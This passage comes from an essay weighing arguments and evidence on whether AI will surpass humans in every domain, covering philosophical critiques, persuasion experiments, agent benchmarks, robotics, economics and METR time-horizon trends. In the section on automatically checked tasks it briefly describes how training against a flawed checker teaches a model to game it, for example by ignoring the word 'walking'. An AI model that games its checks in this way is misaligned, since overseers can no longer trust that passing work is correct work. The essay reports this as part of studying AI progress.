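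One way to repair the proof might be to argue that human behaviour also contains the hard cases, since people can follow algorithms, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps much. People have little working memory and need pen and paper for any long calculation. If the examples include what they wrote down, learning may become much easier. Without that written work, a failure to learn may not be interesting. No person or machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and nobody considers this a flaw in human intelligence.

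Children pick up most human behaviour from a few years of examples, which is further evidence that it is not a worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution gave children a head start, which engineers would have to find for themselves. But the proof does not show how hard it is to find a good starting point, or *inductive bias*. Engineers have found good ones before. Convolutional networks worked so well on photographs partly because their design suits the structure of natural images.

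None of this proves that machines can learn everything people do, and Guerzhoy does not claim it does. A repaired proof would be a serious obstacle to building a human-like machine by training it on human behaviour. It would matter less for a system like AlphaZero, which learned without human games. It would also describe what happens as situations grow without limit, whereas people deal with situations of limited size.

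### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much broader claim, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, whatever the method. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their core argument has not changed since the first edition, though in the second edition they extend it to large language models and add a discussion of practical know-how. In outline:

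1. To match human intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, they would need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, lists seven features that make a system complex in their sense, not just complicated. For instance, its parts, their interactions and its boundary with its surroundings change over time, and a supply of energy keeps it from settling down. It is also chaotic, and averages of its past behaviour are a bad guide to its future. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as machines,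 whose behaviour engineers can predict from fixed rules.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that overcoming the obstacle to AGI would take a bigger mathematical discovery than calculus. Some evidence suggests that brains are at least very difficult to model. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all the connections between them and still could not model the worm's behaviour.

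However, step 3 requires modelling complex systems to be impossible, not just difficult. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes between having no *known* method of modelling them and there being no *possible* method. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they offer no comparable proof. They rely partly on the opinions of eminent physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who tried to model complex systems and concluded that nobody would ever succeed. Rapaport responds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either, though it was later developed.

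Step 2 requires more than engineers need to build an AGI. Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from making another system of the same type. An AGI only has to be the right type of system, just as Chalmers's emulated mathematician does not have to think the same thoughts as the original. Step 2 is a bigger problem for someone who hopes to live forever as a computer program, since they presumably want the program to be like them in particular.

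Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with the complex systems they live among, whereas a machine would have only inadequate models of them. Simon asks how well people cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. People use rough models that are often wrong, and the best ones for hurricanes run on computers. If rough models are good enough for coping, machines can have them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want the reliability of a mathematical proof, but no human driver offers that.

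They have since denied that their argument requires perfection. They say that nobody knows how to model even a parrot's intelligence, at any level of exactness. That is a better argument against building a mind from a blueprint than against training one, which makes step 1 the weakest step. The engineers who built today's language models did not start with a mathematical model of human thought. They chose a design and a training objective, and training produced the rest, which nobody could have specified beforehand. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten writes that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time", and suggests that the argument may instead show that nobody can guarantee such systems are safe.

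Language models also provide a fairly direct test. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastering language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation, because conversations keep taking new turns. Models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, including documents written after the models were trained. They still make mistakes that a person would not, so Landgrebe and Smith can say that this falls short of mastery, but it is much closer than their argument would lead anyone to expect.

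They accept that AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but they do not call it more intelligent, because it cannot solve new kinds of problem. Their argument therefore allows machines to surpass people in one narrow field after another. If it were sound, people would still remain better than any software at dealing with the unfamiliar. No other argument in this group would preserve so large a human advantage, but there is little support for the claims that emulation is the only route and that complex systems are beyond all possible mathematics.

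### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus was one of the first serious critics of AI. When his book *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules for a computer to apply. Dreyfus drew on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger to argue that this approach was bound to fail. According to Landgrebe and Smith, who think he was right, his reason was that when we put a thought into logical form, we state the end product of a tiny fraction of our mental activity.

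Dreyfus based his argument on what it is like to be skilled. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by feel and may not be able to state a rule. Programmers could try to work one out, but it would have exceptions, such as on hills or ice. They would then need rules for recognising the exceptions, and those rules would have exceptions too. People avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, and their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out as important. A computer has only a list of facts, which it would have to search to find the ones that matter.

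This was a good prediction about symbolic AI. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades collecting millions of hand-written pieces of common sense but never produced a program with anything like a person's general understanding of everyday life.

Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess well, but his argument was a worse guide to how well machines could play. In 1967 a chess program called Mac Hack beat him. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. A machine can play better than people by using a completely different method.

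Machines that learn from examples are an answer to the part of Dreyfus's argument about rules. An image classifier learns to recognize dogs without being given a definition of one, and its engineers can't state the rule it uses any more than a skilled driver can state the rules behind their driving. Every step inside the classifier is arithmetic, which follows rules, but Dreyfus's objection was to programming a skill as explicit rules about dogs or roads. He could accept that a skilled brain obeys the laws of physics.

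Language models have also greatly weakened his point about relevance. In the sentence "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", readers know that "it" is the jug. Replacing "tall" with "small" makes "it" refer to the cupboard. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs of sentences like these as a test of intelligence, because solving them seemed to take common sense that nobody could write down as rules. By about 2020, language models were getting roughly nine in ten right.

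Dreyfus anticipated some of this. In the third edition, from 1992, he admitted that neural networks do not need explicit rules, but he pointed out that any set of examples fits countless general patterns. He argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours. Language models generalise in human ways far more often than this suggests, probably because human writing contains so much information about what people need and notice. The image classifiers that respond to features invisible to people show that he was still partly right. Machines also remain relatively weak at physical skills, where a body matters most.

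Dreyfus's argument was strong against one method but is weaker against its successors. It leaves open whether some machine could equal the human mind, because an engineer could try to meet his conditions by giving a robot a suitable body and letting it learn from its own experience. Where people and machines generalise differently, the human way isn't always better. A radiologist and a classifier may rely on different features of a scan, and testing is needed to find out which makes the better diagnosis.

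### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other characters. The instructions are so good that Chinese speakers take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what any of it means. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program can never be enough for understanding. He later put the argument in steps:

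1. A program manipulates symbols according to their form alone.
2. Minds have thoughts that are *about* something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce thoughts about anything.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The most common objection, the *systems reply*, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, one of which speaks Chinese and does not know what the other is thinking.

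Many people find that absurd, but our intuitions about a man looking things up in a book may not apply to a process as large as a language model's. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. At one operation a second, the man would take more than 6,000 years to produce one.

Searle also said that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to make anyone wet, so nobody should expect a simulated mind to think. Rapaport disagrees because he believes that if something consists of processing information, an emulation of it can be the real thing. For example, a simulated calculator adds numbers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether thinking is more like raining or more like adding.

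Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he grants from the start that a program could match human performance. If someone improved the book until the room diagnosed illnesses more accurately than any doctor in China, the man would still understand nothing, and each of Searle's premises would be as plausible as before. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and expect computers to surpass people at everything we can judge by results.

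Searle accepted that some machines can think. He thought that brains are machines, as Rapaport notes, and that an artificial device could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a device could get those powers merely by running the right program.

### How much each argument would protect

The arguments differ most in what people would still do better if they were sound.

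| Argument | What machines would lack | Which machines | Could they still outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | proofs of certain mathematical truths | all digital computers | yes, at nearly everything else |
| van Rooij and colleagues | human-like behaviour in general | those that learn it from data | yes, at tasks they can learn some other way |
| Landgrebe and Smith | the ability to handle unfamiliar situations | all software | only in narrow fields |
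| Dreyfus | skill that depends on a body and a situation | mainly programs with hand-written rules | yes, wherever a different method works |
| Searle | understanding | anything that only runs a program | yes, at everything judged by results |

Searle's argument does not show that machines will perform worse than people, though claims like his are often used that way. Some people say, for example, that machines will never match a good lawyer because they do not really understand the law. This conclusion depends on the premise that nobody can do a lawyer's work well without understanding. Searle's argument does not support that premise, and his story counts against it, since the man in the room does a Chinese speaker's job perfectly without understanding a word.

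The extra premise could still be true of some jobs, but anyone who thinks that AlphaGo does not understand Go has to admit that the premise is false of Go. Law may be different, because new cases differ from old ones in more ways than new Go positions do. Comparing how machines and lawyers handle cases that neither has seen before would test this.

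## Whether the advantage would extend to every domain

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it would rather talk about poetry. Eighteen years later Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov. People made similar guesses about Go, open-ended conversation and proving hard theorems, and machines are now good at all of these. Those who expect machines to surpass us in every domain often argue from this record that machines have gained one ability after another that seemed to need a human mind, so they will probably gain the rest.

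In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The flood had already covered the lowlands, and he expected it to reach the peaks within another half century.

### Is the record a fair sample?

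AI's past successes are a good guide to other domains only if the domains machines have mastered resemble those they haven't. Researchers did not choose domains at random; they worked on chess and Go partly because the rules are exact and the winner is clear. Suppose machines could master every domain with a clear score and none without one. Researchers who tried twenty domains with clear scores would succeed in all of them, but those successes would not be evidence that machines could master the other domains.

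People who make the argument also tend to leave out failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts like his show that AI has often advanced more slowly than people expected, though they don't show that any domain is out of reach.

Persuasion is a useful test because it depends on other people's reactions rather than on fixed rules, and Moravec had placed social interaction among the abilities computers would match last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The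 human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p.

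The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It sent messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This looks more like what Bostrom calls a speed advantage than a quality one, but it still applies wherever people argue by text.

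The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a friend, or a speaker in the same room, might do better than the debaters. Even so, persuasion is some evidence that machines can surpass experts outside games and mathematics, which makes the inductive argument stronger than it was when its main examples were board games.

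### Tasks that a computer can check

Language models first learn by imitating text, and much of their later improvement comes from trial and error, called *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever led to high scores. This can work even if the model rarely succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce about ten correct solutions in 10,000, which is enough to learn from if the checker can identify them.

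Training a model on solutions that pass an automatic check depends heavily on the checker's accuracy. Suppose a model produces 10,000 solutions, ten of them correct, and the checker accepts all ten but also 1% of the incorrect ones. About 100 incorrect solutions will then pass, so only one accepted solution in eleven is right, and training mostly teaches the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Proof-checking software almost never accepts a wrong answer, and neither does a program that applies the rules of Go, but no such software exists for history essays or business plans.

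Even a task that looks easy to check may not be. The developers of one test of AI systems give the example of a request for the shortest walking route. A scoring program that checked only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. A person would notice the error at once, but a model trained on this program's scores could learn to ignore the word "walking".

Progress on tasks that can be checked automatically may not carry over to other tasks, because the checker can reward only what it measures. A proof checker can reward a model for a correct proof but not for choosing a theorem worth proving. Some skills, such as breaking a problem into steps and noticing contradictions, probably help elsewhere, but only tests on tasks that can't be checked automatically can show how much.

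Developers can also try to build better ways of checking a model's work. They can pay people to rate it, which is slow and expensive, or use another model, which is cheap but may reward faults that both models share. If AI systems could reliably judge essays or research, trial and error would work for those tasks too, and the distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks would matter much less.

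### Physical skill

In 1988 Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we are not especially good at it.

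Evolution can't be the whole explanation, because sight is as old as movement and computers learned to recognise objects in photographs more than a decade ago. They learned from millions of labelled photographs, and nobody has collected a similar record of what hands feel and do when they fold a shirt. A robot can gather its own data, but only in real time. If each attempt at folding a shirt takes a minute, a million attempts would take one robot almost two years, and someone would have to crumple the shirt again after each attempt.

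When engineers can simulate a task accurately, an AI can practise it much faster than in real time. In 2023 a drone called Swift, built at the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had trained in a simulator, where a computer completed the equivalent of weeks of practice in less than an hour. Drone racing suits this method because the physics is fairly simple and the fastest drone wins.

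Driving is much less tidy, and machines have become good at it in some cities. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer crashes causing injury over 56.7 million miles than they estimated human drivers would have had in the same places. This is the company's own research, and the cars keep to areas it has mapped in detail, but few people would have called driving through San Francisco a narrow or artificial task.

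In 2026, AI probably lags furthest behind people in manual work that differs from one place to the next, such as cleaning a stranger's kitchen or rewiring an old house. The robotics company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 household robot called NEO, with the first deliveries due in 2026. It planned for human operators to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Their work would also give the company recordings to train on, so the lack of training data may be temporary.

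Forecasts of superintelligence mostly do not cover physical work such as plastering. Genewein and colleagues extrapolate the cost of computing for ten years but explicitly leave out general robotics, since a robot also needs a body, which cheaper computing does not provide. A system could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns cognitive performance, and still be unable to plaster a wall. The claim that machines will surpass us in every domain therefore needs a separate argument about robots. Plastering seems possible for machines in principle, so the main open question is how long it will take.

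### Long and open-ended work

Long tasks are hard for machines partly because mistakes accumulate. If a job has 27 steps and a worker gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job will be right only 44% of the time.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which Mengqi Yuan and colleagues developed at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, tests whether AI systems can do long jobs on a computer. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To submit an expense claim, for example, the system has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, look up employee details in an old report and respond to an email that arrives halfway through. A program checks each result against an average of 27 criteria. Systems get partial credit for meeting some, but complete a task only if they meet them all.

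When the benchmark appeared in June, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It could operate the software well enough but, like the other systems tested, tended to forget constraints, miss new information, guess when it should have asked the user, and finish without checking its work. By late October, *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped with the research, showed Claude Opus 5 completing 44.33% of the tasks and averaging 77.67% when partial credit was counted. It therefore earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it failed, though a partly completed expense claim may be of little use to an employer.

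These figures are less precise than they look. Snorkel AI also lists the same model with the same settings at 31.43%, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a commercial tracker, warned in late November that developers were using different versions of the tasks and the grading. It listed a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 41.7% on a modified version. On speed, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6%, counting partial credit, on a subset of the tasks, taking about 40 simulated minutes per task. A skilled person needs more than twice as long for a typical task in the full set.

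People completed each task while the researchers were preparing the benchmark, so the tasks are possible. But the researchers did not measure how often an ordinary skilled worker meets every criterion on the first attempt. People also forget attachments and misread receipts, so the gap between these systems and a typical office worker may be smaller than the gap between 44% and 100%.

Freelance work gives a more direct comparison with professionals. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of the same name, with 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, each representing about 25 hours of work. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete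 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that the best score had risen to 16.1%, which still left professionals clearly ahead.

In all these tests someone else has decided what the worker should produce. Research is more open-ended: a researcher must also decide which ideas to pursue, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up and start again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. An AI agent got each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded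 the agent's write-ups as they would a conference submission.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, so most of these AI researchers had misjudged where the difficulty would lie.

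The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one paper 2 and the other 1. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways to detect a change in the data, failed, and argued that this kind of detector could not work. The researcher who graded that paper called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

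AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims rather than rethinking the project. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use those judgements to train them to do better research. However, both papers were bad, so this experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers were recognising quality or would have rejected any paper.

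Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near, as they point out. The team repeated one of the two projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same problems. GPT-5.6 Sol also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

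The experiment has no human baseline, so it is hard to say whom the agents failed to match. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and most human researchers given six days on an unfamiliar question would probably not write a paper good enough for NeurIPS either. The result does show that these agents had not surpassed leading researchers at choosing and revising a line of inquiry, and that, unlike people, they failed with time and money left over. Stronger models have since come out, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

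Using more agents may not solve the problem. Imas and colleagues cite experiments in which adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on tasks that required planning in sequence. They also report that OpenAI researchers had trouble getting large groups of agents to divide up mathematical work, because the agents tended to end up working separately.

### Judgement without an agreed standard

Sometimes it is hard to say what "better" would mean. A doctor advising a dying patient has to estimate how likely a treatment is to give the patient another year. Anyone can check such estimates later against what happened to similar patients, and a machine could clearly make better ones. But no later observation will settle whether a 10% chance of another year is worth three months of severe side effects.

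Moral philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. If they do, a machine might know the answers better than we do, but we could not confirm this independently. If the answer depends on the patient's own values, a machine could still be better than a doctor at working out what those values imply, or at noticing that the patient's wishes conflict. But its own values could not be more correct than everyone else's, because on this view no single set of values is the right one.

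Some parts of moral reasoning are easier to compare. A machine may draw on more of the relevant facts, take more people's interests into account and contradict itself less often than a person does. Most people would count these as improvements whatever moral theory they hold. But two advisers can do equally well on all three and still disagree about whether euthanasia is permissible.

Researchers can get around the problem by asking people whose advice they prefer. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues gave Americans moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Appiah's readers might object that he is trying to make them think rather than to please them.

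The experiments on persuasion give a stronger reason for caution. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted changes of opinion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also very bad at sensing falsehood. Their feeling that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false. If people can't tell good factual arguments from bad ones, their ratings of moral arguments may mostly measure how convincing the machine is. A machine that is more persuasive than us could therefore get higher ratings without being any wiser.

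Art raises a similar problem. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that readers who were not experts in poetry could not reliably tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets such as Emily Dickinson and T.S. Eliot. These readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher on qualities like rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested that readers preferred these poems partly because they were easier to understand. ChatGPT therefore surpassed Eliot at pleasing casual readers, but that was not his main aim.

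Experts could judge instead. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1757 that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of the best critics, people with practice, delicacy and freedom from prejudice. A machine could succeed by this standard as an artist if the critics preferred its poems to human ones in a blind comparison. As a critic, it could at most match their verdicts or predict them before the critics decided, because any disagreement would count as its mistake. Unless machines joined the panel, we could not use this standard to show that a machine had better taste than the best human critics.

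Philosophers have no stable standard either, because they still disagree about many of the questions the ancient Greeks asked. A machine could surpass them at finding objections, constructing arguments or getting articles past reviewers. But we could not say that it was better at reaching the truth about free will unless we had some way of knowing that truth.

In parts of areas like these, there is no agreed answer to whether humans or machines are better. Humans therefore have no established lead there, although people sometimes treat these areas as safe from machines. The lack of an agreed answer is also no reason to doubt that machines will surpass us at the parts we can compare.

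### When the person is part of the point

People value some activities partly because of who does them. They sponsor runners in the London Marathon even though a motorcycle is faster, and they pay to watch Magnus Carlsen even though phones play better chess. If your brother apologizes, you want to know that he is sorry, even though a machine might write a more graceful apology than he could.

A rough test is whether people would feel cheated if they learned that a machine had done the work. Few would mind if software had prepared their tax return accurately, but many would mind if a machine had written a love letter they received, even if they had enjoyed it.

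Therapy and nursing fall in between, since patients want treatment that works but may also want another person to care about them. Machines can seem more caring than one might expect, at least when people don't know whom they are talking to. In the charity experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. But a machine cannot give patients another person's time. Much therefore depends on how many people will continue to value that, and the next generation may value it less or more than people do now.

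Activities that require a human participant are a weak objection to the claim that machines will surpass us. A machine can't do the task "a human being runs 26 miles", but only because the description rules machines out. People who say that machines will outperform us at everything presumably mean every task that a machine could attempt. The exceptions matter more for how people will spend their time and earn a living.

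### Being better and having a job

Suppose that in one hour a machine can produce 100 proofs or teach 20 lessons, while a person can produce one proof or teach one lesson. The machine's proofs and lessons are as good as the person's.

| | Proofs per hour | Lessons per hour | Proofs given up for one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both, but it gives up five proofs for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. If the machine teaches one lesson and the two of them spend the rest of the hour on proofs, they produce 96 proofs. If the person teaches the lesson instead and the machine works only on proofs, they produce 100. Economists say the person has a *comparative advantage* in teaching. David Ricardo used the same reasoning in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them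 makes everything more efficiently.

The example assumes that the machine is twenty times as good at teaching, and the person teaches only because the machine has something more valuable to do. It therefore doesn't show that machines won't surpass us, though people sometimes use it to argue that, or to argue that machines can't make us redundant. Someone who looked only at who had which job would wrongly conclude that people were the better teachers. They could also make the opposite mistake, since an employer may replace a good worker with a worse machine because it is cheaper.

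Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a decent wage. If a machine teaches 20 lessons an hour and anyone can rent it for $10 an hour, each lesson costs 50 cents. No school would pay a person more than that for the same lesson, so a person who teaches one lesson an hour earns at most 50 cents an hour. If the machine rented for $1,000 an hour, the limit would be $50. The person's wage therefore depends on how scarce the machines are as well as on comparative advantage.

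Imas and colleagues think AI will make expertise less scarce. Human experts earn high wages partly because they are scarce, whereas a company can copy an AI system's expertise for the cost of the computing. In their economic model, better AI can raise or lower wages. It can make a firm's workers more productive, but it can also lead firms to reorganise, which may cancel out a rise in wages or reverse a fall. Jobs may disappear gradually as machines replace people within firms, or suddenly when firms run by AI outcompete the others. They present these as possibilities within a model, not as forecasts.

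Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can own machines, vote and hire each other, but these advantages are not differences in ability at work.

Wages could rise for a while in jobs that machines still can't do. If a project needs 1,000 hours of work and machines do all but ten, the project can't be finished without the people who do those ten hours, so their time becomes very valuable. Genewein and colleagues expect such tasks to become bottlenecks in the economy, and they point out that the more a bottleneck costs, the more companies will want to automate it.

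## How fast machine and human abilities are changing

People are still better than machines at many freelance projects, most housework and choosing research ideas. How long they stay ahead depends on how fast people and machines are each improving.

### Measuring machines in human hours

In 2025 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure of machine progress, the *time horizon*, which rates a model's ability by how long tasks take people. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

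To calculate time horizons, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and publishes the results in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For a made-up model with h = 4 hours and b = 1, the curve gives these figures.

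| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 27 minutes | 90% |
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |

An employer who needed 99% reliability could give this "four-hour" model only tasks that take a person a couple of minutes. But people aren't perfectly reliable either, and METR averages the times from only their successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting people's failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%.

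In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gave very different growth rates for different periods.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. Several later estimates, including those from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

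The doubling time is better established than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong too.

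The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

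Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was probably this easy kind. But according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), OpenAI's o1 had already reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. That 18-fold gain in 14 months, a doubling every 3.4 months, was all beyond the easy stretch.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because finding the upper limit of a model's ability requires tasks that it fails. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. Even if its horizon were 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be under five months. METR estimated only that the horizon of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, because it considers any higher figure from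 these tasks unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

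### Combining many tests

A single test can't track AI for long, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take.

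On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The change came at about the time developers began using much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The pace has been fairly steady since then, so progress on the index sped up once rather than continuously.

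In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that, as a rule of thumb, a five-point rise on this index goes with a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the recent estimates. The agreement is only modest support, since both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

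Anthropic's progress may have sped up again. After examining the company's internal data, METR reported in November that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible change was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the best score from any company has kept rising at its earlier pace.

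### Tests that ran out

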